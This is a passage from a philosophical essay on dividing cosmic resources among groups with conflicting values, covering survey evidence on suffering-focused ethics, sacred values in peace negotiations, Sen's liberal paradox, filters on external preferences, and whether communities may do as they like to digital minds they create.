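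People gave more symmetrical answers when asked about adding one person to a world. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, 157 participants gave an average of 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. MacAskill has cited this result as evidence that people see the two as equally important. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that this is accurate for only one question and that other parts of the study found significant asymmetries.

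One of those asymmetries concerns large populations. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to rate their preference between a smaller and a larger civilisation, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). For happy civilisations, the average was 5.12 when the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people, but only 3.71 when it was between one billion and ten billion. For unhappy civilisations, it fell from 3.04 to 2.32. So participants slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, and their preference for the smaller unhappy population was stronger when both populations were larger. The Center for Reducing Suffering takes this as evidence that most people care more about preventing huge miserable populations than about creating huge happy ones. It acknowledges that nobody asked participants about astronomical numbers, and some participants worried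 about overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out.

People's answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a pilot study by the same researchers, 172 people were asked about pressing a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffer. The median participant would press it only if the world also had at least 1,000 happy people. The example galaxy falls just short of this 100-to-1 ratio. People may demand more happy people when they imagine being responsible for creating a world than when they judge one.

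Few surveys have tested anything close to a lexical threshold. In one that Tomasik ran in 2015, about 45% of 99 respondents said that no number of extra happy years would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering. They were choosing for themselves, so their answers don't show what they would accept on behalf of a population.

In a newer study, *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) surveyed 2,068 UK adults to measure how much priority people give to those who are worse off. They set the importance of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 on a 0 to 10 scale at 100, and the median respondent valued a rise from 9 to 10 at 49. The results approximately fit a rule that adds up the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction. About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and this group gave no extra priority to the worse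 off. People who understood the questions better generally gave the worse off more priority.

Layard and Oparina compare their result with a 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles over life satisfaction. If a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 100, those choices implied that a rise from 8 to 10 was worth between 2 and just over 12, compared with more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's survey. Both studies suggest concern for the unhappy, but how strong that concern appears depends heavily on the method. The square-root rule also never gives a negative score, so it can't rank any population as worse than having no people.

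### Can happiness outweigh suffering?

Strict negative utilitarianism implies that one person's suffering, even a mild headache, could make a trillion wonderful lives worse than nothing. Supporters of the total view find this hard to believe. They can also argue that human experience is a poor guide to how good life could be. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes possible minds "bubbling over with happiness", with superhuman awareness and understanding.

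Evolution may have made the worst human pain more intense than the greatest human pleasure, since an animal loses more potential offspring from a fatal injury than it gains from any single success. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that this pressure would not apply to designed minds. If this asymmetry is why people think torture outweighs joy, the intuition may not hold for digital minds. But designers could also create suffering worse than anything evolution has produced.

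The total view has its own difficulty, known as the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The view implies that any world of people with flawless, excellent lives is worse than some world where even more people live in torment, provided the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Weighted views imply the same thing but require more of the barely good lives. This is one reason some people prefer a lexical threshold, despite its own counterintuitive results.

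The best-known argument against negative utilitarianism is that it would require anyone who could painlessly destroy the world to do so, since this would end all suffering. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that many people who use this argument hold theories with a similar problem. Traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total wellbeing was greater. Anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because of world destruction but keeps the traditional kind needs to explain why replacement is less objectionable.

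This is a good reply to traditional utilitarians, but not to someone who thinks killing everyone is wrong whatever the consequences, because that person can reject both theories. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid the problem with a revised negative utilitarianism concerned with needs rather than pleasure and pain. Many other suffering-focused views include values besides reducing suffering, and these can provide reasons not to kill.

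### An empty share and a full one

If people with suffering-focused views keep their galaxies empty, a total utilitarian forgoes the 48.5 trillion units of value that each might have contained. An empty galaxy scores zero, so it doesn't reduce the value of the total utilitarians' own galaxies. But if total utilitarians fill their galaxies, a strict negative utilitarian counts each one as an evil, with no goods to offset it. If half of the 20 billion reachable galaxies were like the one in the example, they would contain 10²⁰ people in terrible suffering. The split would have prevented an equal amount of suffering in the other half, but a strict negative utilitarian would still consider the result far worse than an empty universe.

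A total utilitarian can deny that the two complaints are so different. The total view ranks outcomes by their sums and gives zero no special importance. On this view, failing to create 48.5 trillion units is as bad as destroying them, so leaving half the galaxies empty is an enormous loss. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the Epicurean reply that a being who suffers has a problem, while someone who never exists does not. Nobody in the empty galaxy could complain about it, unlike the 10 billion people in the full one. The strength of this reply depends on whether the absence of a good can matter morally when nobody is there to miss it.

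Both sides would nevertheless prefer the 10 billion people not to suffer. Raising their welfare from −100 to +50 would increase the galaxy's value on the total view by about 3%, from 48.5 to 50 trillion. For a strict negative utilitarian, the same change would remove the whole objection. Tomasik therefore favours a compromise that lets people settle space if they take stronger precautions against suffering.

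## Objections from purity, sacrilege and the value of untouched nature

Better precautions against suffering would not satisfy people whose objections have nothing to do with anyone's wellbeing. They could object even to a galaxy in which nobody ever suffers. Someone who objects to a casino on holy ground, for example, would still object if the gamblers were happy. A religious believer may condemn redesigning the human body, or see an artificial mind as a blasphemous imitation of God's work, even if the resulting beings have wonderful lives. Some environmentalists want lifeless planets left as they are.

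### Is impurity a kind of harm?

Psychologists disagree about where such judgements come from. According to moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues, moral judgement rests on several distinct sensitivities. Care and fairness concern how people treat each other. Purity, also called sanctity, concerns the degradation of bodies or sacred things, and its typical emotion is disgust. To isolate purity, researchers wrote stories about offensive acts that seem to have no victim. In one, a family cooks and eats its pet dog after a car killed it. Many people call this wrong, and some still do when they can't name anyone it harms.

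Kurt Gray and colleagues reply that all moral judgement follows a single template, in which someone harms a victim. In experiments published in 2014, they found that people automatically associate supposedly harmless wrongs with harm and suffering, which suggests that people don't just invent victims afterwards to justify their judgements. Gray has also complained that the standard purity stories are bizarre as well as impure, so people may react strongly to them partly because they are weird.

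If Gray is right, some objectors might relax once they learned that nobody on the other share was suffering. But Gray's theory is about perceived harm, and a believer may perceive harm to a soul, to God or to the natural order. So on either theory, many of these objections would remain even if every inhabitant were guaranteed to be happy, whether or not the objections deserve any weight.

### Values without a price

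Many of these objections involve a sacred value, which its holders refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) note in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that sacred values need not be religious, and give racial equality as an example. In what they call a "taboo" trade-off, someone sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, for instance by selling a vote. People find it painful to choose between two sacred values, a "tragic" trade-off, but they can accept it.

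Tetlock and colleagues attribute the offence to the comparison itself. Part of being a friend is refusing to put a price on the friendship, so anyone who names a price, however high, is not much of a friend. They therefore predicted that people would condemn anyone who even considered a taboo trade-off, and more strongly the longer that person took to reject it.

In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between a $1 million liver transplant for a child and other uses of the money. They thought worse of an administrator who saved the child after long deliberation than of one who did so quickly. In another experiment, Christian fundamentalists who had only thought about what-if versions of Bible stories tended to engage in "moral cleansing", acts that reaffirm loyalty to the community's values. A negotiator who agrees to discuss a sacred value may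 therefore lose the trust of their own side before anyone has proposed terms.

Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can also make decisions easier, because people exclude some options from the start. This means people can be enraged by an offer without being tempted to accept it.

We know less about how firm such refusals are when a lot is at stake. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, point out that most of this research used low-stakes settings. They argue that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise, because people can't commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. If so, someone who refuses $1,000 might accept a galaxy. Experiments in a violent conflict give some reason to doubt that deference declines in this way.

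### Offering money for holy land

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

All the participants opposed the compromises. Some were "moral absolutists", who rejected any trade no matter how much it would benefit their people. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. More than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

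The researchers then presented hypothetical peace deals. They randomly gave a third of the participants a basic deal that required a painful compromise, a third the same deal with a material benefit added, and a third the basic deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group took part in two such experiments, one of which is shown in the table. Every deal in the table would also create a Palestinian state alongside Israel.

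| Group | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
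| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

The symbolic concessions were meant to add nothing material. For example, the settlers' basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so Palestinians who renounced the right of return would give up only the claim itself.

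The material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. In one of the settler experiments, absolutists reacted the same way when the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism, rather than money.

Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among the students, and the odds of intense support for a violent response by three-quarters among the settlers. The odds that refugees would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack also fell by about half. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would bring peace, so greater trust in the deal probably doesn't explain the change.

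The study measured people's feelings and attitudes to violence rather than their later actions, and someone who hates a deal less may still vote against it. But the study is good evidence that a larger payment can make agreement harder. A negotiator who assumed that enough money would persuade anyone would keep raising the offer and making things worse.

Other studies have found the same backfire effect, although many of the same researchers ran them. According to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, students at Indonesian religious schools became less willing to compromise over Islamic law when Ginges and Atran offered a material incentive.

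*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports online experiments with 1,997 Iranians. In one, participants considered a deal in which both Iran and Israel gave up nuclear energy. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran or a threat of more sanctions if it refused. For the 14% who held nuclear energy sacred, these additions lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Both rewards and threats can apparently backfire, and a value can become sacred without centuries of tradition.

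The effect did not appear in a second experiment, about nuclear weapons. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that it was specific to nuclear energy, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 75 people in the weapons experiment held a sacred value, and a direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between the two experiments in the effect of the additions.

*What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reports that Israeli settlers in Gaza became more willing to use violence against their government after it offered them real compensation just before evacuating them. Atran also put hypothetical deals to political leaders. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, grew angry at the idea of American aid in return for giving up the right of return: "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." But he said an Israeli apology for 1948, when many Palestinians lost their homes, would be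 important as a beginning.

Abu Marzouk would not have accepted an apology alone, because people had also lost houses and land. Other Hamas leaders indicated that they could keep the right of return as a principle while accepting an apology, the return of a token number of refugees and compensation for victims and their heirs. Atran concedes that they may have been posturing. Still, the replies suggest that people can find money insulting when it is offered in exchange for a sacred claim but acceptable as compensation for a wrong.

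### When two sides want the same place

Splitting resources doesn't help when two views want the same object, as with the temple and the mosque in Nardo's example of the Temple Mount. The political scientist Ron Hassner has argued that sacred places are indivisible because believers regard them as a single whole with fixed boundaries and no substitute. Giving each side half the hill could leave both feeling that they had lost it.

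The usual remedy for an indivisible good is to give it to one side and compensate the other, but offers of this kind angered the absolutists. Offering a million galaxies in exchange for the Temple Mount would be an enormous bribe and might cause great offence.

Sharing the whole place can work better than dividing it. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate 256 possible peace deals, and found that both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. One element with broad appeal was unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone. After the Reformation, Catholics and Protestants in parts of Germany took turns using the same churches. Sharing solves disputes about who may worship at a site, but not disputes about which building should stand there.

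Another option is to leave the holy place out of the bargain. Atran describes the advice of Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, to avoid indivisible moral disputes and negotiate over territory, resources and power. Atran disagrees, because he thinks engaging with each side's sacred values first can make material deals possible. Walt's approach seems more promising for distant galaxies than for the West Bank, since neither side regards the galaxies as holy. The two sides could divide them without settling their dispute over the holy place.

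### Worlds with nobody on them

Some people object to what happens in distant galaxies, even lifeless ones. *The Ethics of Outer Space* (Baum 2016) discusses the view that lifeless places are valuable for their own sake. The philosopher Holmes Rolston argued in 1986 that humans should preserve "projects of formed integrity, wherever found". On this view, natural processes deserve respect because they create everything that exists, even where they have not produced life.

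Baum rejects this, arguing that only experience has intrinsic value because a rock can't enjoy its own existence. Baum also endorses the space researcher Martyn Fogg's objection that humans are part of nature, so there is no clear natural state to preserve. A preservationist could answer that a planet that technology has altered still clearly differs from one that it has not.

The idea has supporters today. In *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*, the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) call for the law to recognise space as an environment and for people to recognise its value beyond human exploitation. Their immediate concerns are military activity and crowded orbits near Earth, but the principle is not limited to the solar system.

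Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose a division between preservation and replacement. Humans and other life would keep Earth and its surroundings. Everything else within reach would be open to "radical optimization", or rearranging matter to produce the most value under some chosen moral theory. As in Forethought's bargain over the Milky Way, supporters of preservation and supporters of replacement would each get almost everything they wanted.

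This suits people who want to preserve Earth, but not those who want to preserve the whole cosmos. Baum and Owe doubt that the whole cosmos should be preserved. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into a dead planet would be good, and conclude that turning dead planets into Earths clearly would be. The argument will persuade anyone who already thinks Earth is valuable because of its life. But a preservationist could condemn both changes, since each destroys something that took billions of years to form.

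Baum and Owe also suggest "exopreserves", protected regions scattered through the developed cosmos. If preservationists only want good examples of each kind of world to survive, a small fraction of the galaxies might be enough. If they think every world counts, they gain nothing from keeping their own share untouched and, like strict negative utilitarians, break even only if they control everything. A strict negative utilitarian would not object to a settled galaxy where nobody suffered, but these preservationists still would.

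Baum and Owe present their division partly as a hedge. If optimisation went wrong and filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, Earth would still have its value. This assumes the failure would have zero value. Someone who saw it as the desecration of billions of galaxies would assign it a large negative value, which preserving Earth might not offset.

### Would distance or secrecy help?

Moving an activity far away helps if people object to it only in a particular place. Someone who wants to keep casinos off the Temple Mount may not mind a casino in another galaxy. Distance helps much less if people object to a kind of act or creature, such as an artificial mind, wherever it exists. Atran reports that people don't discount sacred values for distance in space or time, although the evidence comes from conflicts on Earth and may not extend to other galaxies.

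If each side hid what it did, the other would be less upset, but this wouldn't address the objection of people who think desecration is wrong in itself. They think it is wrong even when nobody finds out, just as an undetected theft is still a theft.

They would also know that they had agreed not to look. Tetlock and colleagues describe moral outrage as extending to people who merely tolerate forbidden ideas in others. A religious leader who signed such an agreement might never learn what happened on the other shares, but could still be condemned at home for allowing it.

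## Which objections to other people's shares should count

A society that divides its resources could disregard what people think of each other's shares. In the earlier formula, this sets *b*, the disvalue of each unit that others control, to zero, so no split can score below an empty universe. Liberal societies already do something similar when they refuse to count a neighbour's disgust as a reason to stop you reading a book in private. But a rule that disregarded every objection would also disregard a neighbour's report that you were beating a child.

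### Sen's theorem

The economist Amartya Sen showed that even a tiny amount of personal liberty can conflict with what everybody wants. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can always meet three conditions:

- Unrestricted preferences: the rule must work whatever preferences people have.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
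- Minimal liberty: at least two people can each settle how society ranks some pair of outcomes, such as reading or not reading a certain book.

Sen's example has a prude, a lewd person and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would get even more pleasure from the prude's shock. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

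- prude: nobody reads it, the prude reads it, the lewd person reads it
- lewd person: the prude reads it, the lewd person reads it, nobody reads it

The lewd person would rather read the book than leave it unread. That is a personal matter, so society must rank "the lewd person reads it" above "nobody reads it". The prude would rather leave it unread than read it, so society must also rank "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it". But both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks "the prude reads it" above "the lewd person reads it". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

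The same thing can happen in a split. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 10, as before, an even split is worth −4.5 to each of two groups that condemn each other. Each gains 0.5 by using its own share, whatever the other does, so both use their shares. But both would prefer an empty universe, which is worth zero to each.

### Ways out of the theorem

In 1975 the economist Julian Blau focused on "meddlesome" preferences, in which someone cares more about another person's private choice than about their own. The prude and the lewd person are both meddlesome. If society discounts such preferences, it no longer has to rank the prude reading the book above the lewd person reading it, and the circle disappears.

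The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people fix some facts by exercising their rights, and that society then chooses among the outcomes that are left. Once the lewd person decides to read the book and the prude decides not to, only one outcome is left. Ungureanu argues that Sen's framework cannot represent rights of this kind, but also that Nozick's answer to Sen is inconsistent with Nozick's own theory of natural rights.

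Allan Gibbard, another philosopher, proposed letting people waive their rights. The prude could then agree to read the book if the lewd person agreed not to, and both would prefer the result. The two groups could likewise agree to leave their shares unused and go from −4.5 to zero.

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends this solution against Sen's replies. Sen complained that it always sacrifices personal rights to meddling. Chang answers that it does so only for people who care more about meddling than about those rights. Sen also suggested that the two might refuse to trade because they believe in minding their own business. Chang says that in that case they don't both prefer the trade, all things considered, so the conflict with the Pareto principle disappears.

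Enforcement is a more practical problem. The lewd person may have no way to make sure the prude reads the book, and each of the two groups would gain 0.5 by secretly using its share after promising not to. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, showed that people who cheat can manipulate Gibbard's system.

### Harm, offence and immorality

Most liberals would discount only some objections, so they need a rule about which ones count. The best-known such rule is the harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which allows society to use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others".

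In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues that much of this depends on what harm means. If harm covers only damage to people's bodies, property or finances, he says, the principle would rule out ordinary limits on commercial development in cities. If it also covers distress, the principle would permit almost any ban, because anything a democracy is likely to outlaw upsets somebody. Including damage to the cultural environment but not distress doesn't help either, because opponents of pornography believe it does this kind of damage.

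British lawyers argued over a similar question after 1957, when a government committee recommended legalising private homosexual acts between consenting men. The judge Patrick Devlin objected that a society needs a shared morality as much as it needs a government, so private immorality can threaten society as treason does. He treated strong disgust among ordinary, reasonable people as a sign that a practice was beyond what society could tolerate.

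H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, replied that Devlin had no evidence that societies collapse when people depart from conventional sexual morality. A society's morality can change without the society ceasing to exist. Hart also argued that if distress at the mere thought of other people's behaviour counted as harm, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously minded. Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967.

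Devlin's argument is much weaker when the groups holding the shares have little to do with each other. It is hard to see how an orgy in one galaxy would weaken a society in another. The argument might even favour dividing the resources, because each group could then enforce its own morality within its share.

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher who wrote four volumes on the limits of criminal law in the 1980s, thought the law could sometimes protect people from offence as well as harm. An offence matters more when it is intense, lasts a long time or is hard to avoid, and the law has to weigh it against the value of the conduct. A disgusting act in a distant galaxy is very easy to avoid, unlike one on a crowded bus.

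Feinberg recognised that people can be deeply offended by acts they never see, such as the mistreatment of a corpse. But they are offended because they think the act is wrong, not because it wrongs them, so banning it for their sake would amount to punishing immorality as such. Feinberg accepted that some harmless acts are evil, but thought this was hardly ever a good enough reason to make them crimes.

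### Filtering preferences

Other filters are meant for a society that tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it is upset merely by knowing a small minority is present. If the majority's discomfort counts, adding up preferences might favour removing the minority.

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering this would cause. Chang points out that the desire needn't be intense, because the total also grows with the number of Nazis. Giving their hatred a lower weight would only raise the number required. With populations spread over billions of galaxies, a majority could easily be that large.

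The economist John Harsanyi gave no weight to antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else.

Dworkin's filter removes more, because it excludes every external preference, meaning a preference about which goods and opportunities other people should have. Chang illustrates the difference between external and personal preferences with Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black people. The applicant may support the policy because it improves their own chances, which is a personal preference, or out of contempt for black people, which is an external one.

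Even kind external preferences can lead to unequal treatment. Dworkin imagines a community where many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If society tries to satisfy these people's wishes, Sarah gets more than others, much as if the constitution had given her preferences double weight.

Hart objected that ignoring the wishes of Sarah's admirers fails to treat them as equals. Dworkin replied that preferences are not like votes. Someone who votes for Sarah's success uses up their vote, but someone who prefers it still has all their personal preferences, which count as much as anyone else's. Dworkin also thinks utilitarians contradict themselves if they hold that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight while working to satisfy a Nazi's preference that those preferences not be weighted equally.

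Chang thinks "contradiction" is too strong, since a utilitarian can consider a belief false and still care that the believer is disappointed. But a government that took that disappointment into account would have to base its policies partly on how many people held beliefs it considered false.

Chang agrees with filtering out external preferences but thinks Dworkin filters out too much. For example, some people recycle out of moral conviction, and if that conviction counted for nothing, a planner would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would therefore count moral convictions when people apply them to their own lives. By extension, a suffering-focused group's wish to keep its own galaxies empty would count, but its wish that other galaxies were empty would not.

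The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell object to all such filters. They argue that any standard giving weight to something besides people's overall utility will sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off. Chang answers by letting unanimous agreement override the filter, so that it applies only when people disagree.

### Three people who object to the same thing

Suppose a group takes apart a lifeless planet to build an enormous computer, which it uses to simulate medieval wars in fine detail. Three people who live on another group's share of resources object. One finds simulated people disgusting. Another believes that the simulated soldiers feel their wounds and that the group is therefore torturing billions of minds. The third is a preservationist who thinks the planet had intrinsic worth. The table shows whether each objection would count.

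| Filter | "It's revolting" | "It tortures minds" | "It destroyed something of worth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm principle, with distress left out | No | Yes, if the soldiers can suffer | Only if destroying a planet is a harm to others |
| Feinberg's limits on criminal law | Very little, because it is so easy to avoid | Yes, if the soldiers can suffer | Hardly ever enough for a ban |
| No antisocial preferences | Yes, unless it comes from malice | Yes | Yes |
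| No external preferences | No | Not as the objector's preference, but the soldiers' own preferences count if they have any | No |

Excluding only antisocial preferences doesn't remove disgust at simulated people, because someone can feel it without wishing them harm. The other three filters remove this disgust or give it very little weight, but they should not also remove the objection to torture.

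Dworkin's filter can avoid this mistake, because it gives no weight to the objector's horror but still counts the soldiers' own desire not to be stabbed. This seems right, since torture is no less bad if nobody on another share hears about it. Dworkin also distinguishes between counting people's convictions and listening to their arguments. The liberals who campaigned for homosexual law reform in the 1960s argued that reform was just, rather than relying on the popularity of their view, and their argument would have been equally good if very few people had agreed with it.

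All this assumes that society knows the soldiers have minds. If the computer's owners say that programs feel nothing, then in their view there is no victim, and the objection to torture is just another external preference. The two sides may agree on the harm principle and on every detail of how the computer works but disagree about whether anyone is being harmed. They can't use the filter to settle this, because they would have to decide who can be harmed before applying it.

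If the owners of a share decide which objections to it count, they are judges in their own case. A slaveholder could have dismissed abolitionists as meddling with other people's property. If the objectors decide, the filter may exclude very few objections, because people readily see victims in acts that offend them, as Gray's experiments on purity suggest. Unanimous agreement doesn't solve the problem either. Two groups who both enjoyed the simulated wars could agree to continue them without asking the soldiers.

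Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, proposes counting the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. For example, a man with pneumonia may ask for a medicine that won't work, but his informed preference is for the one that will. This test is useful when doctors know which medicine works, but much less useful if nobody knows whether a program can suffer, or if people who agree on all the facts still disagree about which beings matter morally.

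The abortion debate shows why it matters how an objection is classified. The New Republic's *A Womb with a View* explains that Dworkin distinguishes two objections to abortion. The "derivative" objection is that abortion violates the fetus's right not to be killed, and the "detached" objection is that it disregards the intrinsic value of human life. The derivative objection resembles the objection about torture, while the detached one resembles the preservationist's. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin (1993) compares the detached objection with the way people regard works of art and nature as inviolable.

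Dworkin argues that most opponents of abortion really hold the detached objection, even when they speak of rights, and that the government should not enforce it. If he is wrong about what they believe, he has removed their main argument by treating a claim that someone is being killed as a claim about value. In *Life's Dominion*, he also describes both sides as agreeing that human life has intrinsic value. *Abortion, value and the sanctity of life* (1997) replies that they agree only in a very weak sense of "intrinsic value".

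Even the detached objection may deserve some weight. First Things' *Getting It Wrong* points out that governments already use coercion and public money to protect wilderness and valuable works of art. Dworkin answers that decisions about procreation are different because they are matters of religious conscience. That answer wouldn't obviously protect people who take planets apart. But a government usually protects wilderness in its own territory, while the preservationist wants to control what happens on someone else's share.

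A society that can't tell whether the soldiers suffer could give partial weight to the objection about torture. If it thought there was a 10% chance that a billion soldiers could suffer, it could consider the simulation as bad as one in which 100 million soldiers certainly suffer. The two sides would probably disagree about the probability too, but the society could at least avoid treating its uncertainty as proof that nobody was suffering.

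### When the objection is in one person's head

Filters on preferences make much less sense for an undecided agent like Jane. Her wish to provide deworming pills for distant children is itself an external preference. If she excluded all such preferences, she would have no reason to give her money away.

These filters are mainly meant to protect people's liberty and equality from others who dislike how they live. In Jane's case, the objection comes from a theory she finds plausible rather than from other people. If she gives 10% credence to the view that simulated soldiers suffer, the objection is evidence that funding the simulation might be terribly wrong. Dworkin's argument about contradiction doesn't apply to her either, because it concerns a society that has accepted utilitarianism and must therefore reject theories that conflict with it. Jane has not yet accepted any theory.

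A society that adds up preferences gives a thousand disgusted people a thousand times the weight of one. Jane would treat their disgust as evidence, and if they all learned it from the same tradition, they may provide hardly more evidence than one person. A single researcher who discovered something new about the program could reasonably change her mind more than all of them could. Disgust alone is also poor evidence, since people have felt it about interracial marriage. Jane could give the preservationist's view whatever credence she thought it deserved, even though most of the filters would exclude it.

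A government has to protect citizens from each other's dislike, and it also has to allow for the possibility that it might be wrong about who can suffer. A way of filtering objections that suits the first job can make the government ignore evidence it needs for the second.

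## Creating new beings as the limit of toleration

The owners of the computer that simulates medieval wars could say that what happens on their share is nobody else's business. People usually accept that defence when everyone involved has agreed to take part. If the owners put on armour and fought each other, outsiders who hated violence would have little reason to stop them. But the simulated soldiers, if they have minds, never agreed to take part and can't leave.

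This suggests a general argument about what a share entitles its holders to do:

1. The best reason to tolerate what a group does on its own share is that the people affected have agreed to it or can leave.
2. A being that the group creates there did not agree to exist, or to the conditions in which its life begins. It may also have no way to leave.
3. So this reason for toleration doesn't cover what the group does to that being.
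4. A right to use a share as one likes therefore doesn't obviously include a right over whoever comes into existence there.

Creating the being may still be harmless or even admirable, but the group can't show this just by pointing out that the galaxy is theirs. The argument also applies to human children, since nobody consents to being born. Anyone who accepts it has to explain why parents may have children and bring them up.

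### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of a world divided among different ways of life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he proposes a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and nobody has to join one. A minimal state protects everyone's rights and does not otherwise interfere. A community may ban books, restrict sex or insist on equal sharing, even though the state may not impose such rules on everyone. A kibbutz, for example, need not let members stay if they opt out of sharing.

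Nozick sorts utopians into three types. "Imperialistic" utopians would force everyone into one pattern of life, "missionary" ones hope to persuade everyone, and "existential" ones only want their pattern to exist somewhere. Nozick's framework suits everyone except the imperialists. Someone who objects to how another group treats the minds it creates is hard to place here. Like an imperialist, they want to control what happens in other people's communities, but on behalf of beings who never chose the pattern they live under.

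Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) summarises the thought experiment behind the framework. You imagine a world and its inhabitants, who are then free to leave for worlds that they imagine themselves. Neither leaving nor creating a world takes any effort or resources. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. Nozick had to add a rule against imagining inhabitants who, by definition, most want to live in your world, because this would make stability trivial. Designers of digital minds might be able to create beings with this preference in reality.

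Leaving a real community is often hard. Nozick accepts that it is more reasonable to tell people not to join a community they dislike than to tell them to leave one where they have built their lives. His remedy is a contract that people can negotiate before they join, which would compensate them if the community later changes. A being created inside the community has no chance to negotiate one. Nozick concedes that children are a harder case, since somebody must make sure they learn about the alternatives, and their community may not want them to.

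### Communities bound only by a right of exit

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures society as a sea of islands, each a community with its own authority, and treats the freedom to leave as the one right every community must respect. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas thinks Nozick's utopia is "achievable outside the state but not within it". A central authority strong enough to enforce liberal standards everywhere would impose one morality on everyone, so he would rather accept that some communities treat their members badly, including their children.

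The standard objection is that children can't leave. In Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, the minimal state's tasks include protecting the right of exit. But an open border is of little use to a six-year-old, and by the time she is old enough to cross it, her upbringing may have left her without the skills to leave or even the idea that she could.

Kukathas can reply that children grow up and that some leave strict communities. This is less reassuring for digital minds, because their owners might control everything those minds perceive. A mind that wanted to leave would also need someone else's hardware to run on, and other groups would have to accept the refugees. Even if just the 10 billion sufferers in the earlier galaxy example asked to leave, their hosts would have to take in more people than now live on Earth.

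Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, reconsiders Nozick's framework for a world with advanced AI. One danger is a "meta-dystopia" of communities whose borders neither people nor ideas can cross. AI systems could screen all incoming information. In the extreme case, a state could manufacture members who share its values and don't want to leave, so it wouldn't need to stop them.

Ramsahoye's remedy is a legal right to enter and leave communities, along with some way for dissatisfied groups to found new ones. If a regime invokes the principle of non-interference to trap its members, outsiders could intervene in targeted, non-violent ways. But the barriers that trap people also protect small cultures from domineering ones. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the part of the article on this problem, considers it an open question whether a community can keep that protection without trapping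 its members.

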